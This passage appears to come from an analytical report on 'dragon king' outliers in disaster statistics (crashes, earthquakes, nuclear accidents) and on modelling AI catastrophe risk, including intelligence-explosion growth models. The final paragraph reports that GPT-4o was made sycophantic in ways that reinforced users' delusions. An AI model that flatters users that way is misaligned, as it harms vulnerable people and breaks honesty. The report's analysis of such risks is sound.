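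They repeated the search with the inward robust max test, allowing for up to ten outliers and trying samples from the top 10 to the top 1,000 drawdowns in each of 11 contracts. Eight contracts still showed outliers, while the Dutch and Swedish indices and the Euro STOXX did not. Testing each contract once at the 0.10 level would produce about one false alarm among the 11, so eight is a strong result, although scanning many sample sizes raises the false-alarm rate somewhat. The tests also have more power here than for wars or epidemics, because the tail is much thinner.

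The number of outliers is less certain than their existence. For the French and British contracts, the number hardly depended on the sample size. For the S&P 500 contract, readers of the same graph could choose any number from zero to seven. For the Spanish contract, some samples gave seven outliers, but Wheatley and Sornette preferred the more stable estimate of one.

The eight contracts also represent fewer than eight independent cases, because their largest outliers all fall on the day of either the London bombings or the flash crash. Apart from its size, there is other evidence that the flash crash was amplified internally. Wheatley and Sornette cite estimates that earlier trades, rather than news, triggered up to 70 to 80 percent of trades at time scales from fractions of a second to tens of minutes, and a finding that this self-excitation increases near crashes.

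Filimonov and Sornette found that larger drawdowns were faster but not longer. This is consistent with a feedback loop in which selling triggers more selling, but the relation might hold for drawdowns of every size.

### Black Monday

The fall of 19 October 1987 is the most famous suspected outlier among market crashes. Schluter and Trede found it unexceptional, but Wheatley and Sornette objected that another fall had masked it, so they tested more events together. They used daily falls in the Dow Jones index from 1977 to 2005, each adjusted for volatility at the time. A power law fitted to the seven largest falls had an α of 1.8, compared with 3.8 for the next 193 (p = 0.02 for the difference). With six suspected outliers, the DK-test gave p-values below 0.04 for every sample, from the 20 largest falls to the 200 largest.

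This is good evidence that the far end of the tail is heavier than the part before it, but weaker evidence for six dragon kings, because Wheatley and Sornette chose both the boundary and the number of suspects from the graph. The causes they give also vary. They interpret October 1987 as the bursting of a bubble and October 1997 as the partial bursting of another, but the third-largest fall, on 17 September 2001, followed the attacks of 11 September. They have no explanation for the fall of November 1991 or for the sixth. They date the sixth to 9 November 1986, a Sunday, but probably meant 11 September 1986, when the Dow fell by 4.6 percent.

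### Forecasts of crashes

If crashes grow out of bubbles, an analyst should be able to warn of them in advance. Sornette and Ouillon give the example of the oil price, which began to collapse in July 2008, and report that Sornette and colleagues had published a prediction in June. They also cite a later analysis in which Akaev and colleagues argue that forecasters could have predicted the collapse up to a year ahead. The second claim is much weaker, because Akaev and colleagues knew the outcome when they fitted their curve.

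Even the published warning is only one success. Suppose a market collapses in one year out of ten, and a forecaster with no skill issues five warnings, each for one year. The chance that at least one comes true is 41 percent. To judge crash forecasts, a reader needs a list of every warning recorded in advance, including those that no crash followed, and a count of the crashes that came without a warning. Such forecasts also could not have predicted every event in the futures data, since nobody could have foreseen the London bombings from price movements.

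### Insured losses and electricity prices

The choice of fit is also disputed for the insured losses that Janczura and Weron tested. Under their fit to the tail, none of the three largest losses (Hurricane Andrew, the Northridge earthquake and the attack of 11 September) is an outlier. Sornette and Ouillon point out that the first two are outliers under a fit to the whole data set.

With the tail fit's α of 0.97, about 1.1 percent of losses above a threshold are more than 100 times that threshold, compared with only about 0.013 percent with the whole-data fit's α, which is about twice as large. The tail fit deserves more trust because the question concerns the tail, which the whole-data fit describes badly. The list also mixes storms, earthquakes and a terrorist attack, so no single amplifier could account for the three largest losses.

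The same interval test did find dragon kings in electricity prices. Janczura and Weron examined hourly prices from 2007 to 2009 in Germany and in the Australian state of New South Wales. According to Sornette and Ouillon, the tail fit showed almost no outliers in the German prices but systematic outliers in the Australian ones.

The mechanism behind electricity price spikes is unusually clear. Suppliers cannot store electricity in bulk, so the price depends on the most expensive power station needed at that hour. Some buyers routinely bid the highest price allowed, because all buyers in an auction pay the same final price and a high bid seldom raises what they pay. When demand comes close to the available supply, those bids can set the price, which may rise a hundredfold within hours. An analyst could check this explanation by comparing the spikes with the spare capacity at the time. The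 statistical evidence is less secure, because the interval is unreliable for the very largest events and neighbouring hours are not independent.

### Characteristic earthquakes

Each whole step up in earthquake magnitude means about 32 times as much energy. According to Li and colleagues, the Earth has about 150 earthquakes of magnitude 6 or more in an average year, 10 to 15 of magnitude 7 or more, and one of magnitude 8 or more. Seismologists call this roughly tenfold drop per step the Gutenberg-Richter law, which corresponds to a power law of earthquake energies.

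The characteristic-earthquake model, which Schwartz and Coppersmith proposed in 1984, adds a surplus of large events to this law, on the theory that each fault segment tends to break as a whole at fairly regular intervals. Forecasts based on related ideas have done badly. According to Sornette and Ouillon, Kagan and Jackson checked a 1979 map of danger zones and found that large earthquakes had been more frequent where the map showed low risk. Nishenko then made forecasts precise enough to test, and the earthquakes after 1989 did not support them either. Before the Tohoku earthquake of March 2011, Japanese hazard estimates still relied on fault segments and treated a magnitude 9 earthquake in that region as essentially impossible.

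Parkfield in California had been a standard example of the characteristic earthquake model. In *Characteristic earthquake model, 1884 -- 2011, R.I.P* (2012), Kagan, Jackson and Geller show that its earthquakes fall within the range expected under the Gutenberg-Richter law, without the surplus at magnitude 6 that the model implies. Sachs and colleagues disagreed, because the law fitted to smaller local earthquakes gave a largest magnitude of about 5.65 and the 2004 earthquake reached 5.95. A difference of 0.3 is well within chance. If the law predicts an average of one earthquake of magnitude 5.65 or more per record, it predicts an average of half an earthquake of 5.95 or more, and about 39 percent of records would contain at least one that large.

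*How to quantify earthquake predictability?* (2026) calls the characteristic model an oversimplification and presents the dragon-king theory as a proposed alternative. Unlike a characteristic earthquake, a dragon-king earthquake need not recur or stay within one fault segment. It only has to be larger than the power law for its surroundings predicts and to grow by a process that smaller earthquakes lack. This makes the theory harder to refute with evidence about recurrence, so judging it depends more on the tests of size.

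### Haicheng and Tangshan

The Haicheng earthquake struck north-eastern China on 4 February 1975, after a swarm of smaller shocks had led officials to evacuate the area. The Tangshan earthquake followed 17 months later without an official warning and killed nearly 240,000 people. Li and Sornette tested whether each was unusually large for its area. They argue that a worldwide sample hides local outliers, much as a table of human heights hides real differences if it ignores sex and age.

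Their main innovation is to define the neighbourhood from the earthquakes themselves. They spread each event into a smooth hill on the map, with higher hills for larger magnitudes, and added the hills together. A cluster is an area where the total rises above a chosen level. They used only levels at which the largest clusters hardly changed shape. Within each cluster they found the range of magnitudes that follows the Gutenberg-Richter law and applied the inward robust max test to the events above it.

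The ranges below cover three sea levels. The moment magnitudes are lower than the catalogue's local magnitudes and imply about a quarter as much energy.

| Earthquake | Magnitude | Tested against earlier events | Against later events | Against both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haicheng | 7.4 (local) | 0.006 to 0.010 | 0.056 to 0.076 | 0.047 to 0.060 |
| Haicheng | 7.0 (moment) | 0.009 to 0.014 | 0.110 to 0.154 | 0.119 to 0.155 |
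| Tangshan | 7.9 (local) | 0.039 to 0.053 | 0.019 to 0.031 | 0.023 to 0.034 |
| Tangshan | 7.5 (moment) | 0.113 to 0.141 | 0.064 to 0.095 | 0.070 to 0.105 |

Most of the later events are aftershocks, which make a poor comparison group. A main shock typically exceeds its largest aftershock by about 1.2 magnitude units. Sornette and Ouillon cite work by Helmstetter and Sornette that reproduces this gap in a model where all earthquakes follow the same law. Yet under the null hypothesis of the outlier test, a gap of 1.2 has a probability of 10^(−1.2), or 6 percent, so an ordinary main shock will tend to look nearly significant beside its own aftershocks. Haicheng's p-values against later events, at local magnitude, are about what this effect alone would produce, and Tangshan's are somewhat lower.

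Comparing each main shock only with earlier events avoids the aftershocks but introduces a different bias. Haicheng's cluster has no event before November 1970, so the test compares the largest earthquake of a 54-year record with only the four years before it. The ancient floods added to the Colorado River gauge record caused the same problem. If earthquakes had occurred at a steady rate, the record would contain about 13 such four-year periods, and a result with a p-value of 0.01 would turn up by chance in at least one of them about 12 percent of the time. The real rate was far from steady, so this correction is only rough. Li and Sornette also warn that the fitted law may be biased because few events came before either main shock, especially Tangshan.

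They propose a different physical pathway for each earthquake. At Haicheng, fluids moving through the rock and spreading cracks would have weakened the fault over a long period. The foreshocks, ground tilt, and changes in groundwater and radon fit this account, and they are evidence other than the earthquake's size. At Tangshan, the rupture would have jumped between several segments of a complex fault system, with each break helping to set off the next. Studies of the seismic waves and ground movements support a rupture over several segments.

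These accounts are plausible, but they don't yet form a single theory. On Sornette's diagram of coupling and diversity, system-wide events should appear where faults are strongly coupled and alike, but the explanation for Tangshan relies on complicated faults, which ought to be less alike. There is also no settled magnitude at which the special process takes over. Li and colleagues cite computer simulations in which ruptures that stop by themselves reach at most magnitude 6 to 6.5, while larger ones run away. They also cite a study of 14 subduction zones that found a change in the distribution near magnitude 8.1. Worldwide yearly counts fall about tenfold per unit of magnitude from 6 to 8, with no surplus above 6.5, although pooling regions could hide one.

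Li and Sornette also took a preliminary look at four more earthquakes, including Tohoku and a magnitude 4.2 event at an Icelandic site that produces geothermal energy and stores carbon dioxide. Nearly all the p-values were 0.02 or less. But they skipped the clustering step, and for Tohoku and for Wenchuan in China they used the aftershock area as the boundary. The main shock therefore determined which earthquakes it was compared with, the kind of arbitrary choice their method was meant to remove. They present these results only as a reason for further testing.

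### Ranking the cases

Laboratory fracture remains a stronger case than any of these. The ranking below puts first the cases where an excess in size and independent evidence of a mechanism support each other:

| Case | Evidence from sizes | Evidence for a separate mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Flash crash, 2010 | Outlier in all three American contracts under the corrected test | Separate measurements of trades triggering trades |
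| Electricity price spikes in New South Wales | Systematic outliers, but from an unreliable interval | Auction rules and scarce supply, open to direct checking |
| Chernobyl and Fukushima | Suspects on both measures, but the result changes with the test and sample | Failure of successive barriers |
| Stock market crash, October 1987 | Part of a heavier tail of about six falls | Burst of a bubble, diagnosed afterwards |
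| Haicheng earthquake | Low p-values mainly against the preceding four years | Foreshocks and signs of moving fluids |
| Tangshan earthquake | p-values from 0.02 to 0.14 | Rupture across several fault segments |
| European futures, 7 July 2005 | Clear outlier in five contracts | External shock |
| Insured losses | No outlier under the tail fit | No common mechanism |

Haicheng could rank higher in the table if the same signs of moving fluids appeared before other earthquakes that exceeded their local power law, but not before earthquakes that stayed within it. The ranking of the nuclear accidents is harder to raise because a better test would need more large accidents.

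## Estimate risk when the tests cannot decide

The tests do not show whether a separate mechanism produces the largest wars, epidemics and nuclear accidents. Anyone setting a safety budget or an insurance premium still needs an expected loss, which can depend almost entirely on whether that mechanism exists.

### A model with two parts

Suppose that each event above u follows the fitted power law with probability 1 − ε, and comes from a dragon-king regime with probability ε. The chance that an event exceeds size x is then

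P(X > x) = (1 − ε) × (x/u)^(−α) + ε × G(x)

where G(x) is the chance that a dragon king exceeds x. The mixture model that Wheatley and Sornette use as a test has the same form, but it estimates ε from a visible cluster of outliers. A record that contains no dragon king has no such cluster, so ε and G must come from other evidence.

When α is above 1, the power law has a mean of αu/(α − 1), and the average size of an event is

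(1 − ε) × αu/(α − 1) + ε × D

where D is the average size of a dragon king. With u = 1,000 deaths and α = 1.5, ordinary events kill 3,000 people on average, and only one in a million kills more than 10 million. Suppose that a dragon king kills 10 million. If ε is 1 percent, the dragon-king regime adds 100,000 deaths per event, more than 30 times what the power law contributes.

### How little an empty record rules out

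If every event has the same chance ε of being a dragon king, n independent events include none with probability (1 − ε)^n. The upper limit on ε at 95 percent confidence is the value that makes this probability 5 percent:

ε = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

After 50 events without a dragon king, the limit on ε is 5.8 percent, and for larger n it is close to 3/n. In the example, an ε of 5.8 percent adds 580,000 deaths per event, which makes the average almost 200 times the power law's. To show that dragon kings add no more deaths per event than the 3,000 from the power law, the analyst would need a limit of 0.03 percent, and therefore about 10,000 events without a dragon king. At one event a year, that would take 10,000 years, and the mechanism would have to stay the same throughout.

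Fifty events are also too few to distinguish well between the plausible values of ε. If ε is 1 percent, a record of 50 events has a 61 percent chance of containing no dragon king. Someone who first thought ε was equally likely to be zero or 1 percent should still see a 38 percent chance that it is 1 percent after finding no dragon king in the record. The expected toll would be about 41,000 deaths per event.

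Finding a dragon king shows that the regime exists, but its frequency ε remains very uncertain. If one of 50 events is a dragon king, the 90 percent confidence interval for ε runs from 0.1 to 9.1 percent.

These limits assume that an analyst would recognise a dragon king, which is safe when the regime's events kill 10 million people, but not when some of them are mid-sized. They also assume that ε stays constant. If a new technology creates the mechanism, events from before the technology put no limit on the current value of ε.

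### When the power law has no finite mean

When α is 1 or less, the average size of an ordinary event is finite only because something limits the size, such as the world's population in the case of deaths. Wheatley and colleagues use the mean of a power law that stops at a maximum size H:

mean = [α/(1 − α)] × [H^(1−α) − u^(1−α)] / [u^(−α) − H^(−α)]

For α = 1 the mean is u × ln(H/u)/(1 − u/H) instead. With u at 1,000 deaths, H at 8 billion and dragon kings that kill 10 million, the average deaths per event are:

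| α | No dragon kings | ε = 1% | ε = 5.8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 3,000 | 103,000 | 583,000 |
| 1 | 15,900 | 116,000 | 595,000 |
| 0.5 | 2.83 million | 2.90 million | 3.24 million |

At α = 0.5, dragon kings of this size hardly matter, because the power law already gives each event a 1 percent chance of killing more than 10 million people. The maximum, H, matters much more. For this α the mean is exactly √(uH), so lowering H from 8 billion to 80 million cuts the average from 2.8 million deaths to 280,000. The largest event on record is a poor guide to H unless several events have ended near that size. Far larger dragon kings would matter, since ones that each killed 4 billion people would add an average of 40 million deaths per event at ε = 1 percent.

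Nuclear accidents are an example, with α near 0.55 and about one accident a year costing more than $20 million. Wheatley and colleagues estimate an average cost of about $1.5 billion a year if no accident can cost more than Fukushima, and about $5.5 billion if the maximum is ten times higher. (With α = 0.55, their formula gives about $4 billion for the higher maximum.) They see no sign in the data that accidents have reached a limit, and they point out that making New York or Zurich uninhabitable could cost tens of trillions of dollars. Insurers avoid the problem by writing a maximum into the contract, which leaves losses above it to governments.

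They also tried modeling dragon kings with a second power law, with α = 0.4, for accidents above $1.1 billion. A one-in-a-hundred year costs $54 billion without the second power law and at the lowest accident rate they considered plausible, compared with $332 billion with it and at the highest rate.

### Where a value for ε can come from

An engineer can estimate ε by listing the ways a system could fail and multiplying the probabilities of the steps in each. The nuclear industry calls this probabilistic safety assessment. The model for the Leibstadt plant in Switzerland has more than 200 initiating events and over 10,000 pages of documentation.

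In *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*, Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018) compared such models with the accident record. A core-damage rate of one in 100,000 per reactor-year implies 0.15 accidents in the 15,000 reactor-years worldwide up to 2018. There were five, counting three reactors at Fukushima, a rate of about 33 in 100,000. Even if Fukushima counts as one accident, the chance of three or more accidents at the model rate is only about 1 in 2,000. The comparison makes the models look worse than they are, because reactors have become safer and the old accidents raise the average. A deeper problem is that nobody can prove that the models include every possible failure. The American regulator's models did not capture 30 percent of the significant near misses between 2000 and 2010.

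Analysts can also estimate the accident rate from precursors, which are events that would have damaged the core if something else had also gone wrong. They estimate the chance that each precursor would have become an accident, add up these chances, and divide by the years of operation. If 1,000 reactor-years contain 20 precursors, each with a 0.5 percent chance of becoming an accident, the estimated rate is 0.1 accidents per 1,000 reactor-years, or one in 10,000 per reactor-year. Because precursors are more common than accidents, this method can track changes in the rate over time. For American reactors, the estimated rate fell by two orders of magnitude after Three Mile Island, and more recent values agree roughly with the engineering models. That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the chances assigned to the precursors come from the same kind of model.

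The analyst estimates ε by dividing the accident rate by the rate of all events above u. Accidents costing more than $20 million happen about 0.0025 times per reactor-year. If every core-damage accident were a dragon king, a core-damage rate of one in 10,000 reactor-years would make ε 4 percent, one in 100,000 would make it 0.4 percent, and the historical average would make it 13 percent. All three estimates are probably too high, since the core damage at Three Mile Island did not become a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl. In *Comprehensive Empirical Assessment of Nuclear Power Risks*, Sornette and Ayoub (2022) combine a large precursor database with their own engineering models, and fit a power law plus a separate runaway regime to the severities.

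Engineering models are harder to build when nobody can list the failures in advance. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that this is the case for advanced AI, and that there are few methods for putting probabilities on catastrophic scenarios. They describe an adapted form of safety assessment that assigns each risk to a band instead of a single probability.

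Expert judgment is the usual substitute. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, a structured survey of opinion, with 272 experts. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely each level was over five years. To get ε from the probability given to the catastrophic level, an analyst has to subtract the probability that the power law already gives to events of that size, because the experts' figure includes ordinary events that happen to grow very large. Experts also get almost no feedback on forecasts of events that have never happened. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) concludes that such judgments may be necessary where data are sparse, but that researchers have not explored their limits well enough for frontier AI.

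### Borrowing a distribution

If a new system has no record of its own, analysts have to base even the ordinary part of the model on other data. Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, proposes borrowing the distribution of a similar, older system and adding a small probability ε of an extreme failure, whose size comes from a heavy-tailed distribution. Experts choose ε at first, and analysts revise it as data arrive.

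Perrier's example is an invented delivery business that forecasts demand, picks goods in a warehouse and delivers them. When AI takes over picking, the average time falls from 10 units to 8, but the robots have a 2 percent chance of an extreme delay. Perrier simulated the whole chain in two ways. In the version with correlated delays, using AI at all three stages lowered the 95th percentile of the total from 43 to 31 but raised the average of the worst 5 percent from 50 to 63. A manager who looked only at the 95th percentile would have missed the added danger. In the version where each stage moved between working and failed states, the 95th percentile rose as well, from 91 to 167.

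The heavier tail is an assumption of the simulation, so the results illustrate the method and are not evidence about AI. The example also contains a mistake that is easy to repeat. The "extreme" component for forecasting errors has a mean of about 3.7, while ordinary errors have a standard deviation of 10, so large errors are rarer in the added component than in the ordinary one. An analyst should check that G(x) is well above the borrowed tail at the sizes that matter.

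### Joining scenarios to loss estimates

An ε is hard to criticise without a scenario to explain it. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) propose in *Dark Speculation* that one group write detailed catastrophe scenarios and a separate group of insurance underwriters estimate the probability and cost of each. An agency would combine the estimates, publish them with the scenario and start another round.

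The proposal takes its idea from the American terrorism insurance programme, which sends insurers descriptions of imaginary attacks. In one, a car bomb explodes on a named street corner in Atlanta on a Tuesday morning and scatters 15,000 curies of caesium-137, which a light wind carries about 10 kilometres north-east. Each insurer estimates its losses on the buildings and workers it covers. The programme mainly asks for losses, so the part of the proposal that estimates a scenario's probability is less tested.

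The analyst assigns each scenario j a yearly rate rⱼ and an average loss Dⱼ. If the scenarios don't overlap, they add the sum of rⱼ × Dⱼ to the expected yearly loss, and ε is the sum of the rⱼ divided by the yearly rate of all events above u. Carpenter and colleagues show that an analyst who notices a scenario with probability π counts, on average, a fraction π of its contribution. For a catastrophe that kills 10 million people and has a yearly chance of one in 1,000, an analyst with π = 0.2 would on average count 2,000 expected deaths a year instead of 10,000.

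This result measures the error against the underwriters' own estimates, not against the true risk. If the underwriters overestimate the probability tenfold, the analyst who ignores most scenarios is closer to the truth. Carpenter and colleagues consider exaggerated fears, and they keep the writers separate from the underwriters so that the underwriters can give a frightening story a very low probability. This safeguard is sensible, but people tend to find detailed stories more believable, even though each added detail makes a story less probable. They also concede that writers may favour dramatic or familiar scenarios, that one disaster can set off another, and that some catastrophes will remain unimagined.

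### Reporting a range

Leaving the dragon-king regime out of the model sets ε to exactly zero, which no finite record can justify. Including it makes the answer depend on a number with little support. In the example with α = 1.5, raising ε from 0.01 percent to 1 percent raises the average toll from 4,000 to 103,000, and a record of 50 events is compatible with both values of ε. An advocate who wants a larger figure can also choose a larger D.

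The regime belongs in the main estimate if the written mechanism gives a rough size for the events and something other than event sizes, such as a precursor rate, supports ε. Otherwise it belongs beside the main estimate as a labelled scenario. Wheatley and Sornette also advise treating an outlying tail as one scenario in an ensemble. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), an untested framework for deciding whether to deploy AI systems, separates the expected loss from the loss under a stated scenario and allows a figure for the tail only when there is a defensible loss distribution.

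A report can then show how the answer depends on the two unsupported numbers. For the same example, the average deaths per event are:

| ε | Dragon king kills 1 million | 10 million | 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| 0.1% | 4,000 | 13,000 | 103,000 |
| 1% | 13,000 | 103,000 | 1 million |
| 5.8% (limit from the record) | 61,000 | 583,000 | 5.8 million |

The analyst should mark which rows are based on evidence, name the source of that evidence, and repeat the table for other plausible values of α. Averages can also mislead when most decades contain no disaster, so the report should include the chance of at least one dragon king. At one event a year, that chance over 50 years is 5 percent if ε is 0.1 percent, and 39 percent if ε is 1 percent.

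A range this wide can still support a decision. Suppose a safety measure would prevent half of all dragon kings that kill 10 million people, and a government considers it worth the cost if it saves at least 10,000 lives per event above u. The measure saves 5 million × ε lives per event on average, so it is worthwhile when ε is at least 0.2 percent. Experts whose estimates run from 0.5 to 5 percent should all support the measure, even though they disagree by a factor of ten. If their estimates run from 0.05 to 0.5 percent, the decision depends on whether ε reaches 0.2 percent, and further work on precursors or engineering models should aim to answer that.

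## Ask whether an AI catastrophe would be a dragon king

No AI system has caused a disaster on the scale of a great war or a pandemic, so nobody can test whether such an event would be a dragon king. An analyst can still ask which smaller events to compare it with, and whether the mechanisms that researchers propose would produce a separate class of giant events. The choice of comparison events almost determines whether the catastrophe would be an outlier in size. Some of the proposed mechanisms would produce a cluster of giant events, while others would produce an ordinary power law.

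### The record to compare it with

Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, call a risk catastrophic when it affects about a tenth of the world's population. Suppose an AI disaster killed that many people, or 800 million. Clauset's law for wars between states gives a 10 percent chance that a record of 51 wars would contain an event at least as deadly. Under that law, even several billion deaths might not stand out. Wheatley and Sornette's law for outbreaks since 1960 gives a chance of 1 in 33,000 for a record of 168 outbreaks. The disaster would therefore look like an outlier among epidemics but not among wars. In some cases, analysts could defend more than one choice of record. For example, a pandemic that terrorists engineered with AI's help would belong in the records of epidemics, terrorist attacks and AI incidents.

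Past AI incidents seem the most natural comparison, but few of them killed anyone and their harms have no common unit. The AI Incident Database, a public collection that depends on volunteers and press reports, lists more than 1,000 cases in which AI systems caused harm or nearly did. According to Grey and Segerie, these include car crashes, biased hiring decisions and leaks of personal data.

Counting only deaths does not help much. Suppose an analyst finds 50 fatal incidents, of which 45 killed one person, four killed two and one killed three. With u at one death, 45 of the log excesses are zero and the other five add up to 3.87. Hill's estimator then gives an absurd α of 12.9 because it assumes that sizes vary continuously. Fitting a power law for whole numbers gives about 2.8. Even under that law, the chance that the record would contain an incident with 100 or more deaths is only about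 1 in 20,000. A single crash of an airliner with faulty AI software would therefore be an extreme outlier, although airliners have crashed for many other reasons and killed hundreds. The test would flag it only because the record had contained no airliner crashes.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, July 2026) tried to construct an AI equivalent of road deaths per mile driven. It combined cases from the incident database and lawsuits with OpenAI's and Anthropic's published counts of moderation actions, banned accounts and reports of child abuse material. The resulting index tracks incidents, although insurers would prefer to measure losses in money. From 2023 to 2025, it roughly doubled each year, while an index of usage grew by about 350 percent a year. Incidents per unit of usage therefore fell by about 80 percent over that period. The fall appeared in 44 of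 the 45 recalculations that left out one or two of the data series.

That is encouraging about the rate of incidents, but Trout and colleagues acknowledge that it gives no information about their sizes. The series also change for reasons unrelated to harm. A company that invests more in detection reports more violations, and press coverage rises and falls with public interest. In 2024 OpenAI removed a large number of shared links after a policy change. Trout and colleagues left these removals out because they would have made up more than 80 percent of the company's voluntary moderation actions that year.

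Trout and colleagues also see signs that the largest losses per incident are growing. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy, a mistake that cost hundreds of dollars. By 2025 a Minnesota solar company was suing Google, claiming that false statements in Google's AI search results had cost it contracts worth tens of millions. Trout and colleagues warn that losses "could become heavy-tailed" if nobody controls the largest ones.

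The largest loss would grow with the number of incidents even if the distribution stayed the same. If that number doubled each year for three years, the largest loss would typically grow eightfold when α is 1. For it to grow from hundreds of dollars to tens of millions, α would have to be about 0.2. Either incidents became more serious, or the Air Canada case was well known but wasn't the largest loss of its year. The second explanation is plausible, since Trout and colleagues chose the cases as illustrations, not because they were the largest losses of each year.

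Analysts also cannot easily fill the gaps. Trout and colleagues note that AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, often fail silently by producing plausible but wrong results. Many lawsuits end in private settlements. The length of the tasks that agents can complete doubles about every four months, so even a perfect record of losses from 2024 would describe systems that few people still use. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) uses losses in neighbouring fields, from small customer disputes to billion-dollar failures of payment systems, only to check that its range of loss sizes is plausible. It does not estimate how often AI agents would cause such losses.

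If an AI catastrophe killed everyone, nobody would be left to test whether it was a dragon king. After n events without a dragon king, the upper limit on the chance of one is about 3/n. That limit is also doubtful for extinction, because an analyst can only examine records that don't contain an extinction. Any evidence about such an event has to come from studying the mechanism that could cause it.

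### AI research that speeds itself up

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design a still better machine, setting off an "intelligence explosion". AI already does part of the work of AI research. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites a company report that by mid-August 2026, OpenAI's coding agents were running for 3.1 workdays for every workday of its human staff, but cautions that running time does not measure how much research the agents contribute.

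Their model has two main parameters. The first, λ, measures how strongly extra research labour speeds up progress, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If AI does all the research, and the amount of research labour grows in proportion to software capability A, then

dA/dt = c × A^(1 + λ − β)

where c is a constant. When λ is larger than β, capability heads for infinity at a definite date, like the damage in a cracking material. Li and colleagues use estimates by Chan and colleagues of 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β. If growth starts at a rate that would double capability every 4.5 months, the date is 16.7 months away.

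Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, objects that this equation treats feedback as instantaneous. Each AI system takes time to design and train before it can help build the next one, an interval Ord calls the generation time. Capability can become infinite by a fixed date only if infinitely many generations fit before then, so the generation time has to shrink rapidly toward zero. If the generation time never falls below some minimum, growth can still outpace every exponential curve, but capability stays finite at every date. Li and colleagues prove a similar result for a fixed delay between an improvement and its use in research.

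Neither paper estimates how much damage an intelligence explosion would do. To see what distribution of sizes it could produce, suppose that something interrupts the growth at random, on average once every 12 months. The cause could be a government, a shortage of chips or a technical failure. Suppose also that the damage is proportional to the capability reached by then. The three kinds of growth give these results:

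| Kind of growth | Chance of passing 10 times the starting capability | 1,000 times | 1 million times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, doubling every 4.5 months | 29% | 2.4% | 0.06% |
| Feedback with a three-month delay | 25% | 7% | 3% |
| Feedback without delay | 44% | 27% | 25% |

Exponential growth produces a pure power law because the chance of avoiding interruption for t months is e^(−t/12) and the time needed to reach a given capability is proportional to the logarithm of that capability. The resulting α is 0.54, close to Clauset's estimate for wars, and the largest events require no special mechanism.

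With a three-month delay, the tail is heavier than any power law. The chance falls by a factor of about four between 10 and 1,000 times the starting capability, but by less than three between 1,000 and 1 million times. On logarithmic axes, the largest events would lie above a line fitted to the smaller ones, but events would still occur at all sizes and have the same cause.

Of the three models, only feedback without delay produces a separate group of events. A quarter of its episodes reach the date of divergence without interruption, since e^(−16.7/12) is 0.25, and then grow until they hit some ceiling. These events end up at similar sizes, which is the pattern of a dragon king. But this model is also the least realistic, because it needs generation times that shrink to zero.

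A low ceiling could also create a cluster in the other models. With a delay and a ceiling at 1,000 times the starting capability, 7 percent of episodes would end at that ceiling. Ord lists several possible ceilings, including the limits of silicon chips, neural networks and available training data. He expects the growth rate to rise as AI takes over more of the research, settle at a fast exponential rate set by the shortest achievable generation time, then fall as capability nears its ceiling.

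The weakest assumption in the table is that damage is proportional to capability. A far more capable AI might do no harm, while a modestly more capable one might be enough to cause the worst outcome.

Feedback need not make growth diverge. Li and colleagues quote an estimate of λ/β with a 90 percent range of 0.73 to 2.09. The distribution they chose to match this range gives a 26 percent chance that the ratio is below one, in which case growth never diverges. Companies or governments could also slow the feedback by moving an increasing share of AI labour away from capability research as capability rises. With the central estimates, moving 47 percent of that labour at ten times today's capability and 85 percent at 1,000 times would turn divergence into exponential growth. Moving a constant share would only delay the divergence.

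Preventing divergence would not make the growth safe. Ord points out that a simple tenfold speed-up would pack ten years of progress into each year. Li and colleagues give an example in which growth never diverges and nearly all AI labour eventually goes into oversight, but oversight keeps falling further behind capability.

### How much warning feedback would give

Li and colleagues also calculate how soon an observer could tell that an intelligence explosion was under way. They suppose that improvements, or "ideas", arrive at random, and that each one raises the rate at which the next arrives. An observer watches the waiting times and has to decide whether ideas are arriving at a constant or accelerating rate.

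Let ℓ be the increase in the logarithm of the rate after each idea. The evidence from the k-th waiting time is roughly proportional to (kℓ)², so n waiting times supply evidence proportional to ℓ²n³. The number of ideas needed to decide therefore grows as ℓ^(−2/3). For error rates of 5 percent and a small ℓ, it is

n ≈ 3.2 / ℓ^(2/3)

The exact results for four sizes of idea are:

| Improvement from each idea | Ideas needed | Average time to decision | Average time left before divergence |
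|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 6.6 months | 10.1 months |
| 10% | 30 | 11.4 months | 5.6 months |
| 100% | 9 | 17.3 months | 1.7 months |
| 900% | 5 | 24.9 months | 0.3 months |

An observer gets the warning with most of the time still left if progress consists of many small steps, but almost too late to use it if progress consists of a few large ones.

These figures are optimistic, because a real observer would not see every idea or know in advance the starting rate and the size of the acceleration. If the acceleration could be arbitrarily small, no test with a fixed number of ideas would work for every case. Ord reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. Whether growth diverges depends on how the feedback behaves at all later levels of capability, so measurements over a limited range can neither confirm nor rule out divergence. He suggests that governments require leading companies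 to report their generation times.

Even if we knew the model exactly, the date of divergence would be uncertain. If each idea doubles capability, Li and colleagues put the average time to divergence at 19 months, with a 90 percent range of 10 to 32. Suppose a safety measure takes a year to prepare and must be ready in time in 95 percent of cases. Work on it would have to start while capability was still expected to take at least 5.6 months to double. The example starts with an expected doubling time of 4.5 months, which is already too late to meet that requirement.

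### Many copies of one model failing together

Businesses' AI agents depend on a few underlying models. According to Trout and colleagues, three companies (Anthropic, Google and OpenAI) supply more than 80 percent of the market, so a flaw in one company's model could reach thousands of customers at once. In 2025 OpenAI made GPT-4o more agreeable, then reversed the change a week later after many people found the model sycophantic, including in ways that reinforced users' delusions.

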